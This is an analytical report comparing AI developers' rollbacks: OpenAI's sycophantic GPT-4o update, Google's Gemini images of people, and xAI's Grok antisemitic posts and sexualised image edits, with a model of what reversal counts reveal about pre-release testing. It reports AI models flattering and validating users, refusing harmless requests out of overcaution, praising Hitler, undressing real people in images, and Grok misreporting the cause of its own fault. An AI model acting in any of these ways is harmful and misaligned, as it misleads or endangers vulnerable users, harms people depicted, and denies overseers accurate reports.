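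This result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs-up ratings had helped train the model and were also among the measures OpenAI used to compare it with the old version. Learning to win approval would make the model faulty and also improve its results on such a test. In its first account, OpenAI also said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time; someone who enjoys compliments at first may come to distrust them.

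Only the hands-on testing, which OpenAI staff call a "vibe check", produced a warning. The two main sources differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the New York Times investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

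Both versions could be accurate if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but did not record it as a formal finding. If the employees are right, the warning was much more useful than OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" suggests, because it specified the fault that users found days later.

OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and the unease of some experienced staff who had tested the model. It launched because trial users had liked the model, and a week later it called this "the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, since testers dislike something about many candidate models, and a company that stopped every launch for that reason would release very little. But the testers' complaint should have counted against this launch because it concerned a behaviour that none of the tests measured, so good scores on other things did not address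 it.

### The version that OpenAI restored

A rollback removes a defect only if the earlier version didn't have it. On 29 April, OpenAI told users they were back on a version with more balanced behaviour, which was probably true compared with HH. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, a late March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had already publicly blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the annoying personality, in a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI didn't go further back because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

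*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says instead that OpenAI went back to a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The late March version is more likely, because the newspaper had employees as sources and gave a reason for the choice. OpenAI also says it returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version", which fits an update from the month before better than one from five months earlier.

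Measurements from later that year also suggest that the problem outlasted the rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with GPT-5 in August, includes a sycophancy score for the latest GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad answer, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were less common with the new model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The card also reports that OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in service that spring, which suggests that the rollback had not fully fixed the problem. It gives no separate scores for HH and GG, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy the rollback removed.

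The exposure time therefore depends on how the coder defines the defect. If it is the extra flattery that arrived with HH, exposure lasted 5 to 6 days. If it is excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, exposure began no later than the end of March and lasted more than four months, until GPT-5 became the default on 7 August. For paying users who went back to GPT-4o, it continued until February 2026. The longer figure seems more informative for an overseer who cares about harm, but it needs a note that the fault was milder for most of the period.

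The harm may have been serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't prove that sycophancy caused the crises, and the reporting doesn't tie each one to a version of the model. At least one began before HH existed. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by November the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

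That spring, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. After GPT-5's release, the company examined a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. This figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed, but it shows how many vulnerable users a change of tone can reach.

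The complaints that led to the rollback came from people who noticed the flattery and disliked it. The people most at risk believed it, so they had little reason to complain. A fault that the most at-risk users don't notice can persist for months without causing a rollback, and rolling back a more blatant version can give the impression that the developer has fixed it. Adler raised this doubt within days of the rollback in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* He also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

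### What became of the promised changes

The most demanding promise in OpenAI's second account, of 2 May, was to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. The company said that its safety review would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, and that it would block a release because of testers' judgement or rough measurements even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its offline and A/B tests, check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec, and give hands-on testing more weight. It planned an optional "alpha" trial for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. The first account had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities.

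OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least at first, and the GPT-5 scores were the result. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. That makes the improvement on the fixed test harder to interpret, because a model can also lower such a score by flattering people in ways the scorer misses. Outside evidence supports a real improvement on the related problem of users in distress. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

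OpenAI's published tests then shifted toward mental health and emotional reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. According to the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI had added two subjects to its standard pre-release safety tests: signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests on simulated conversations about emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.992, where 1 would mean no unacceptable messages.

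OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) continues these tests, but its safety section has no separate score for sycophancy. Sycophancy and emotional reliance overlap, but a test for reliance could miss a chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan to a user who feels no attachment to it. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the result, but outsiders can't track the original defect from one model to the next, which was the main use of a published score. Some users still complain of flattery, though the reporter's own five tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not support those complaints.

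Rates from ordinary use would help more. Anthropic published some in 2026, which Willison quotes. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the companies used different conversations and definitions, but they show that a developer can measure sycophancy after release and publish the rate itself. OpenAI gave only the percentage by which its rate had fallen.

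There is better evidence that OpenAI changed how it uses A/B tests. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it reviewed the trial conversations for unwanted answers on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and found no increase. The equivalent test in April 2025 had mainly shown whether people liked the model. OpenAI also became more open about small updates. In October 2025 it published safety results comparing the 15 August and 3 October versions of the same default model. Earlier, it might have given such an update only a line in the release notes. The evidence for the promised alpha trial is less clear. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. These were selected partners rather than ordinary users who volunteered.

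The promise to block launches over behaviour is the hardest to check, because the public learns of a blocked launch only if OpenAI discloses it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The model had to pass them before staff could use it widely. These are blocking tests of behaviour in a broad sense, but OpenAI introduced them as part of its precautions for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are weak evidence of whether it would now hold back a chatbot whose tone worried its testers.

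The commercial pressure behind the original decision continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to the New York Times. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. Users returning daily was one of the measures on which HH had done best. Georgetown Law (2025) thought that OpenAI's plans to measure and reduce harm to distressed users left many questions open.

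OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and gave declining use as the reason. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. The count leaves out the retirement as routine, but if that report is right, the retirement resolved part of the problem that remained after the April 2025 rollback.

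### How the record changed over time

What an overseer could have known about the case depended heavily on when they looked.

| Date | Source | What a coder could add |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | OpenAI's first account | A rollback for sycophancy; too much weight on short-term feedback |
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI's second account | Day-by-day timeline; no launch test for sycophancy; testers' doubts overruled |
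| August 2025 | GPT-5 system card | A sycophancy score for the GPT-4o that stayed in service |
| November 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | The restored version was also sycophantic; testers had discussed sycophancy before launch |

The rollback count would have gone up by one on the first of these dates and stayed there, but only the later entries help to judge the developer. The overruled warning and the missing test are evidence of weak pre-release assurance, and they call for different remedies. OpenAI could write a new test in weeks, while giving testers the authority to stop a popular update would mean changing who decides whether to release it. The quick mitigation and the detailed account count in the company's favour, but only as evidence of how it acted after release.

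Most of the damaging facts came from OpenAI. Willison had criticised its first account as relatively thin, but he compared the second to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. Without the second account, outsiders would not have learned that anyone had objected to the launch until employees talked to reporters. A developer that restored an old model and explained nothing would also have one rollback counted against it, but with fewer damaging facts on record. An overseer therefore has to record how much a developer disclosed as well as what it disclosed.

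## Comparing two other cases: Gemini's images of people and Grok's antisemitic posts

Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have published less about their best-known reversals than OpenAI did about the GPT-4o rollback. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people after the chatbot drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities. In July 2025, xAI paused its chatbot Grok's replies to people on the social network X after Grok praised Hitler.

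The fault in Gemini reached users for about three weeks and the one in Grok for 16 hours. Google then kept Gemini's images of people switched off for six months, while Grok was posting again within days. The evidence about the two companies' checks suggests that Google's were better, although an overseer with only these figures would probably conclude the opposite.

### Gemini's images of people

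Google added image generation to its chatbot on 1 February 2024, a week before renaming it from Bard to Gemini, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026). The launch post, Google's *Bard’s latest updates*, lists limits on violent, offensive and sexually explicit images, filters against pictures of named people, and a hidden watermark, but doesn't mention historical accuracy.

Users found the fault in Gemini's images of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) dates the first complaints to Wednesday 21 February, though at least one post criticising the images had appeared the day before. Users shared pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Others reported that Gemini would not draw white people at all. Google replied that Wednesday, saying that showing a wide range of people was generally a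 good thing but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". It paused Gemini's generation of images of people on Thursday morning.

The exposure time was therefore 21 days, from 1 to 22 February. Complaints spread only near the end of that period, and Google acted within a day or two. The reason to record for the withdrawal is accuracy.

On 23 February, Google senior vice-president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, someone walking a dog, but the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also "over time" become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan didn't say whether this happened during development or after the launch. If it happened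 after the launch, users encountered the refusals for less than 21 days.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* describes a step that Raghavan left out, in which Gemini rewrote a user's request before passing it to the image model. The rewriting could add details about ethnicity or gender. A request for a German soldier of the 1930s could therefore become a request for soldiers of several ethnicities, which the image model drew as instructed. Such rewriting has a sensible purpose, because image models otherwise tend to reproduce the stereotypes in their training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it a well-intended feature that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024).

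An offline evaluation should have caught this. It would have needed two lists of requests, one where variety is welcome and one where the user's description or the historical setting determines what the people look like. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures. Google seems to have prepared for those problems but paid too little attention to the one its own correction introduced.

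Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco that the mistake with Gemini's images was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Brin was speaking informally and didn't say which tests Google had run, but the remark is still good evidence because it came from an insider and reflected badly on the company. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI who was guessing from outside Google, told Platformer that the people responsible probably hadn't had the resources to do the work properly in the time available.

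The pause did not affect Gemini's text answers, although some of them drew similar criticism. Gemini had answered that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Within days, its answer addressed Stalin's responsibility for millions of deaths, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Google had apparently mitigated the text problem without a withdrawal, so a count of reversals would include only the image problem, which the company could not patch quickly.

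### How the images of people returned

On 26 February Hassabis said that the paused feature should be back in the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). The next day Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and more thorough evaluations and red-teaming.

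A second memo from Pichai in April, *Building for our AI future*, reported some progress. Pichai wrote that Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features and investing more in red-team testing and in broader evaluations of whether answers were accurate. Google also moved its Responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, closer to the people who build the models. These changes fit the promise, but the memo covers the whole company, does not mention the image feature, and gives faster execution as one of its aims.

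Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in stages, replacing the Imagen 2 image model with Imagen 3. On 28 August 2024 it announced early access for paying users, in English. Google's *New in Gemini* says the company had made technical improvements and used better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles. The new version would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people, or any depictions of minors.

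The length of the pause depends on which users the coder counts. The first paying users waited a little over six months. The release notes list the feature for all subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid plan, only on 9 October, seven and a half months after the pause began. Free users waited about a year, until around February 2025, when Li found the feature working on some free accounts (*Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*).

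Google gave no error rates for the old feature or the new one, so outsiders can't measure the improvement, though they can do so roughly for sycophancy in OpenAI's models. The only figure came from Brin, who said in early March that Gemini should be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. The public could not generate images of people then, so it is unclear what the figure describes. His remark suggests that Google had assembled test cases within two weeks of the pause, which it could presumably have done before the launch.

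Gemini's release notes have entries for the launch of image generation and for the return of images of people, but none for the pause. A coder who relied only on the developer's change log would have missed this reversal.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Anyone on X can ask Grok a question by tagging its account, and the answer appears as a public post. After complaining for weeks that Grok repeated the views of established media, Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that xAI had improved it significantly. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these posts contained Nazi references that no user had asked for.

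xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, meaning software that prepares what the model receives. The update unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions, ones that xAI had retired. It was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the pause at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July.

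Slow detection accounts for only part of those 16 hours. xAI says it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate at once. Even if it noticed as late as noon, Grok kept posting for another three hours while staff looked for the cause. Users were sharing screenshots the same day, and it isn't clear whether xAI or its users noticed first. The exposure time is slightly too short, because it covers only the period in which Grok wrote new posts, and people could still read the old ones until xAI deleted them.

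During the incident, Grok's account described its earlier posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI's later explanation does not mention an earlier model. A coder should ignore a chatbot's remarks about its own faults, since the chatbot can produce a plausible cause without having any information about the real one.

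xAI identified three kinds of instruction as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to continue in whatever tone a thread already had, including a hateful one.

A small offline evaluation in which Grok answered a few dozen hostile threads would probably have revealed this. Releasing the update to a small share of replies first might have revealed it too. xAI's statement describes tests it ran after the incident, but none that the update had to pass beforehand.

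### Was the model itself at fault?

xAI maintained that the update was independent of the underlying language model. It removed the retired code, restructured the system around it, and began publishing the new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the code was the whole cause, this should have removed the defect. Two pieces of evidence suggest that it was only part of the cause.

The first is a prompt that xAI itself had published. Over the 4 July weekend, the company added instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The second instruction closely resembles the retired line about offending people. xAI was deliberately steering Grok in this direction that week, whatever happened in the code. Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI at the Poynter Institute, the journalism organisation that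 owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

However, the timing partly supports xAI's account. The Verge reported on the new published prompt on 7 July, before the code change that night, and the worst posts came after the change. The published prompt alone doesn't seem to have been enough to cause them.

On 12 July, within hours of the apology, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that he had spent several hours trying to avoid both "woke" answers and "mechahitler" through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He added that the next foundation model should be much better. Musk was therefore placing at least some of the blame on the model's weights and training data, which included posts from X. He may have been talking about Grok's general tendencies,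 or about the newer model that xAI had released in the meantime, so the remark does not directly contradict the company's account of 8 July.

xAI's tests can't show whether another model would have reacted as badly to the three instructions. The company found them through ablations, removing parts of the prompt one at a time and checking whether the behaviour stopped. Such tests all use the same model, so they can identify only which instructions set off the behaviour. Giving the same instructions to a different company's model would have helped to show whether it reacted as badly, but xAI reported no such comparison.

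Most likely, the code change triggered the posts and the model was unusually easy to trigger. The retired instructions had presumably been used earlier without a comparable scandal, so something newer probably contributed. A coder should record the trigger as known and the model's part as disputed. The model's part matters for the remedy because, if the model was susceptible, deleting three instructions would leave it so, and a different instruction could trigger similar posts.

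xAI had little time to look into this before its next release. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July, one day after the pause and two days before it published the cause. The launch had been planned before the incident, so it was not a response to it, and a coder should treat the change of model as routine. But it meant that a new model went out while staff were still investigating the old one. Czopek thought that the factors behind the posts were likely to persist in Grok 4. By the time of the apology Grok was also replying on X again, so the pause lasted less than four days.

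### Recurrence as a test

Developers usually end their explanations by promising new procedures, which outsiders can rarely inspect. But outsiders can see whether the same kind of fault reaches users again. Here, two faults are of the same kind if the same check should have caught both. The subject of the offensive output matters less, since one missing check can let through offensive output on many subjects.

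Grok had already had two incidents in 2025 that xAI traced to changes in its instructions.

| Date | Fault | xAI's explanation | xAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok ignored sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had changed the prompt, thinking it would help | Removed the instruction after users pointed it out |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and other topics | Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt | Promised to publish its prompts and prevent changes without review |
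| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | A code update had brought back retired instructions | Paused replies, removed the code and published the new prompt |

xAI blamed the three faults on a well-meaning employee, an employee acting without authorisation, and old code. In each case, text that steers Grok changed, the change reached everyone on X, and xAI corrected it only afterwards. xAI could have stopped all three by reviewing and testing every change to the text that the model receives. The February explanation is the least reassuring, even though that fault was the mildest. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, but a company that depends on each employee's judgement for changes to its production prompt has no adequate review.

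The July incident began less than eight weeks after xAI promised, on 15 May, that employees would not be able to change the prompt without review. The company hasn't said whether anyone reviewed the July update. Each possible explanation reflects poorly on its pre-release assurance: xAI skipped the review it had promised, the review was too weak, or the review covered the prompt but not the code that adds further instructions to it.

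xAI also had a specific warning. In mid-May Grok had posted that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. After that, questions about Jews and the Holocaust were an obvious addition to any set of offline tests, and they would have had a fair chance of exposing the July fault.

xAI's promise to publish prompts had some value, since reporters could read the "politically incorrect" instruction before the worst posts appeared. But the instructions that xAI later blamed came in through the code, so the published prompt was not enough to predict what Grok would do.

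Grok's record probably looks somewhat worse than it would if its answers were private, because strangers can see and share its mistakes. Many of the same mistakes might go unnoticed in a chatbot's private conversations, which is a reason for caution when comparing xAI with other developers. But this difference in visibility does not explain why the same gap remained open at xAI from February to July.

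Gemini does better on this test. Google does not appear to have paused images of people again. It later withdrew Gemma from AI Studio over another accuracy problem, but that involved a different model producing false text about a real person, which a test for historical images would not have caught. Google's better result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fault had fewer opportunities to recur. The company kept the feature from most users for up to a year and then brought it back with tighter limits.

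### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could alter photographs of real people by sending Grok a short text request, and many did so to undress women and children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

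xAI's restrictions came in two steps, both of them under pressure from regulators.

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 9 | X replies to Ofcom; xAI limits image generation and editing to paying subscribers |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | xAI restricts image editing for all users and blocks images of real people in underwear or similar clothing where they are illegal |
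| 15 | Ofcom welcomes the change and continues its investigation |

After the first step, anyone who paid could still use the tool. Nolan (2026) reported that the change followed widespread condemnation, and Downing Street complained that it turned unlawful images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether. The second step also covered paying subscribers, but it blocked revealing images only in places where they are illegal. Musk appeared to blame "adversarial hacking" for the images, Newswav reported, but a plain request had usually been enough to produce them.

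Regulators pressed xAI to act. The first limit came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that the second followed concerns among regulators around the world. But Ofcom (2026) had asked what X was doing to comply with the law, and its public account doesn't mention a request to switch anything off. Under the coding rules, the decision therefore counts as the developer's, with a note about the pressure. Free users lost a feature they had been using, so the event is a pause, and the later filters are mitigations within it. The national blocks belong in the separate record of government decisions.

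At least 15 days passed between the start of the AI Forensics sample and the first limit, and 20 days before the second. The exposure may have continued even after that. In June 2026 International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still hosted on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relays findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok was also still generating new sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok in October.

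Whether this was a recurrence depends on how broadly the coder defines the missing check. A review of prompt changes would not have caught the fault, which lay in what the image tool allowed, but a proper risk assessment before release should have. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X met its duty to reassess the risks of illegal content before making any significant change to its service. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open. Vergnolle's study of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. The narrow definition seems better for the main record, since almost any shipped defect would count as a recurrence under the broad one. The image case should still make an overseer less willing to accept that the July 2025 incident was an accident with old code.

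### What the durations measure

Grok's 16 hours of exposure are very weak evidence about xAI's checks before release. Exposure starts only after those checks have failed, and its length depends on how soon somebody notices the fault and how easily the developer can switch it off. Grok's posts were public and shocking, and xAI could stop all of them by disabling one account's replies, so the exposure could still have been 16 hours if xAI had not tested the update at all. Gemini's images, by contrast, appeared in private conversations, and only when someone asked for the sort of picture that exposed the fault. The image-editing case supports this reading, because xAI took at least 15 days to impose a partial limit on a tool that many of its users wanted.

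Vergnolle cites more direct evidence about xAI's capacity for checking. The Washington Post, drawing on internal documents, reported that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI released both the July update and the image tool with almost nobody whose main job was to prevent major harms.

The six months of Google's pause measure how long the company took to decide that a replacement was good enough. They don't count as exposure time, because nobody was receiving faulty images from the feature while it was off. Several things unrelated to the original checks could have lengthened the pause. Google waited for a new image model, and it had strong commercial reasons to avoid a second failure, given that Quiroz-Gutierrez links the affair to a $90 billion fall in the market value of Alphabet, its parent company. A less careful developer could have restored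 the feature after the two weeks Hassabis had predicted, and the shorter pause would have made its record look better.

A long pause can also be a bad sign. Google may have needed months because it had to build an adequate way to test such images, which would fit Brin's remark about testing. Caution could also explain the length of the pause, so the case for weak assurance at Google rests on Brin's remark and on the fact that ordinary requests exposed the fault. A fairly simple test would probably have stopped both companies' releases, but xAI's came after two similar incidents and a promise to review such changes.

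| | Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | New image feature, tuned to show a range of people | Code update that brought back retired instructions |
| Check that should have caught it | Offline test with requests for which variety is wrong | Review of the update; offline test with hostile threads |
| Who noticed | Users | xAI and users on the same day; order unclear |
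| Exposure time | 21 days, possibly less for the refusals | 16 hours, plus the time needed to delete posts |
| What the developer undid | Images of people, for six months to a year depending on the user | Replies on X, for less than four days |
| What it explained | Two causes, one day after the pause; no error rates | Three kinds of instruction, three days after the pause; the model's part is disputed |
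| Whether it recurred | No second pause known; fewer opportunities | Third fault of this kind in five months |

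## Working out what a count of reversals says

A reversal is normally counted only after a developer releases something with a serious fault, somebody detects the fault, and the developer decides to undo the release. Weak pre-release checks raise the count because more faults reach users. Good monitoring and a willingness to act also raise it, because the developer finds more of those faults and undoes more releases. Two developers with the same count can therefore differ widely in how many faults they release and how many they catch.

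### A model with four terms

The number of reversals to expect in a year is the product of four terms:

expected reversals = n × p × d × r

Here n is the number of releases, counting every update, and p is the chance that a release contains a defect. If it does, d is the chance that somebody detects the defect while the release is in use, and r is the chance that the developer reverses the release once it knows. A low p means good pre-release assurance, while a high d and r mean a good response afterwards.

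Suppose that two imaginary developers, A and B, each make 20 updates in a year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shipped defect (p) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance of detection (d) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chance of reversal once detected (r) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Expected shipped defects | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| **Expected reversals** | **1.62** | **1.62** |
| Defects that nobody detects | 0.20 | 2.40 |
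| Detected defects that the developer doesn't reverse | 0.18 | 1.98 |
| **Defects left in place** | **0.38** | **4.38** |

Developer B ships three times as many defects as Developer A and leaves more than eleven times as many in place, yet both have the same expected number of reversals. The chance that any one update ends in a reversal is 0.081 at both companies, so the two counts follow the same distribution, and a longer record of reversals wouldn't help the overseer tell the developers apart.

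The count also varies a good deal from year to year by chance. Even if nothing changes, either developer has about an 18% chance of no reversals in a year and a 7% chance of four or more. An overseer who saw no reversals one year and four the next would be tempted to look for a cause, but the increase could be due to chance alone.

The model allows at most one defect per release and assumes that every reversal removes a real defect, which Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 may not have done. It also treats every unreversed defect as left in place, although the developer may have mitigated some of them. Developer B's 1.98 known but unreversed defects are therefore the most that its users could still be fully exposed to.

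### What a rise or a fall can mean

Developer B's count could change the following year for several reasons.

| What changes at Developer B | Expected reversals | Defects left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.62 | 4.38 |
| Better tests halve p to 0.15 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| Managers become reluctant to reverse, halving r to 0.225 | 0.81 | 5.19 |
| Better monitoring raises d to 0.90 | 2.43 | 3.57 |
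| Weaker tests raise p to 0.45 | 2.43 | 6.57 |
| The developer makes 30 updates, not 20 | 2.43 | 6.57 |

Developer B's count of reversals can halve because its tests improve or because it becomes less willing to reverse releases. Better tests also halve the number of defects left in place, whereas reluctance to reverse increases it. Likewise, the count can rise by 50% because of better monitoring, weaker tests or more updates, and only better monitoring leaves users better off. Several of these factors will probably change together, since in the few months after an embarrassing rollback a developer is likely to add tests, monitor more closely and change who decides about launches.

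### Facts that separate the terms

To find out which term changed, the overseer needs to know more about each event than that it happened.

To estimate p, it helps to know whether the developer had a relevant test and whether it overruled a warning. If no test existed, other faults of the same kind may also have reached users. If a test existed and the faulty release passed it, the test was inadequate. The word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code passed weeks of internal testing, so more tests of the same sort would probably not have caught it. An overruled warning reflects worst on the developer, because it had the information and launched anyway. Better tests won't lower p much if the people who approve launches discount bad results. But outsiders usually learn of a warning only if the company or its employees disclose it, so the lack of a known warning is weak evidence that there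 was none.

Recurrence suggests that whatever the developer did after the first fault didn't lower p enough for faults of that kind.

Who found a defect is evidence about d. A developer whose own monitoring caught one defect would probably also catch others that users don't notice. When users found it first, d depends largely on how visible the defect was, so it varies between defects at the same company. Users readily notice Nazi remarks in public posts but often miss flattery that they enjoy. A defect that comes to light months later, in a system card or a journalist's investigation, suggests that d was low at the time.

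Exposure time includes both the time a developer takes to recognise a problem and the time it then takes to act, so it is most useful when the overseer can separate the two. The first depends on the developer's monitoring, while the second depends on its willingness to act and on how technically difficult it is to restore an old version.

Known defects left in place are the missing half of r, which the overseer could estimate like this:

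r = reversals ÷ (reversals + known defects not reversed)

This gives 1.62 ÷ 1.80, or 90%, for Developer A and 1.62 ÷ 3.60, or 45%, for Developer B. This one additional number would be enough to distinguish the developers, but it is the hardest to obtain because companies normally keep their lists of known, unfixed faults internal.

Applied to the cases reconstructed above, these facts give a rough reading of each term for the kind of fault involved.

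| Case | Checks before release (p) | Detection (d) | Willingness to reverse (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weak: no test for sycophancy, and managers overruled testers' doubts | Quick for blatant flattery, slow for the milder kind | Mixed: OpenAI undid the update but restored a version that was also sycophantic |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Weak: ordinary requests exposed the fault | Slow: users found it after almost three weeks | Strong: Google acted within a day or two and kept the feature off |
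| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Weakest: third fault of this kind in five months | Quick, helped by public posts | Strong in this case; weak for the image tool six months later |

The evidence about p is the strongest, because in all three cases a fairly simple check would probably have stopped the release. The evidence about r is the weakest. These cases are on record because the developer reversed, so r will look high in almost any collection of them. It looks lower only in cases where a developer knew about a fault and tolerated it for a time, as with xAI's image-editing tool, and an overseer who collects only reversals will miss most of these.

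### Two readings of the same reversal

One argument for reading reversals as a sign of poor assurance is that a developer that has undone five releases because of real faults must have shipped at least five defects, whatever its d and r. The count is therefore a minimum for the number of shipped defects, and a good response afterwards cannot lower it. These defects also matter to users, who had already received the faulty answers by the time the developer acted.

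However, a minimum is a poor basis for comparing developers. Developer A's expected count captures 81% of its shipped defects, while Developer B's captures only 27%. The minimum is closest to the true number of defects for the developer that finds and reverses the largest share of them, so ranking developers by it favours those that find or reverse a smaller share.

Supporters of the more favourable reading point out that every developer ships some defects, because no set of tests covers everything that millions of users will do. The chance that a developer removes a given defect after release is d × r, which is 0.81 at Developer A and 0.27 at Developer B. A developer that reverses an update also loses whatever was good in it and publicly admits a mistake, which makes a reversal more credible than a promise to take safety seriously.

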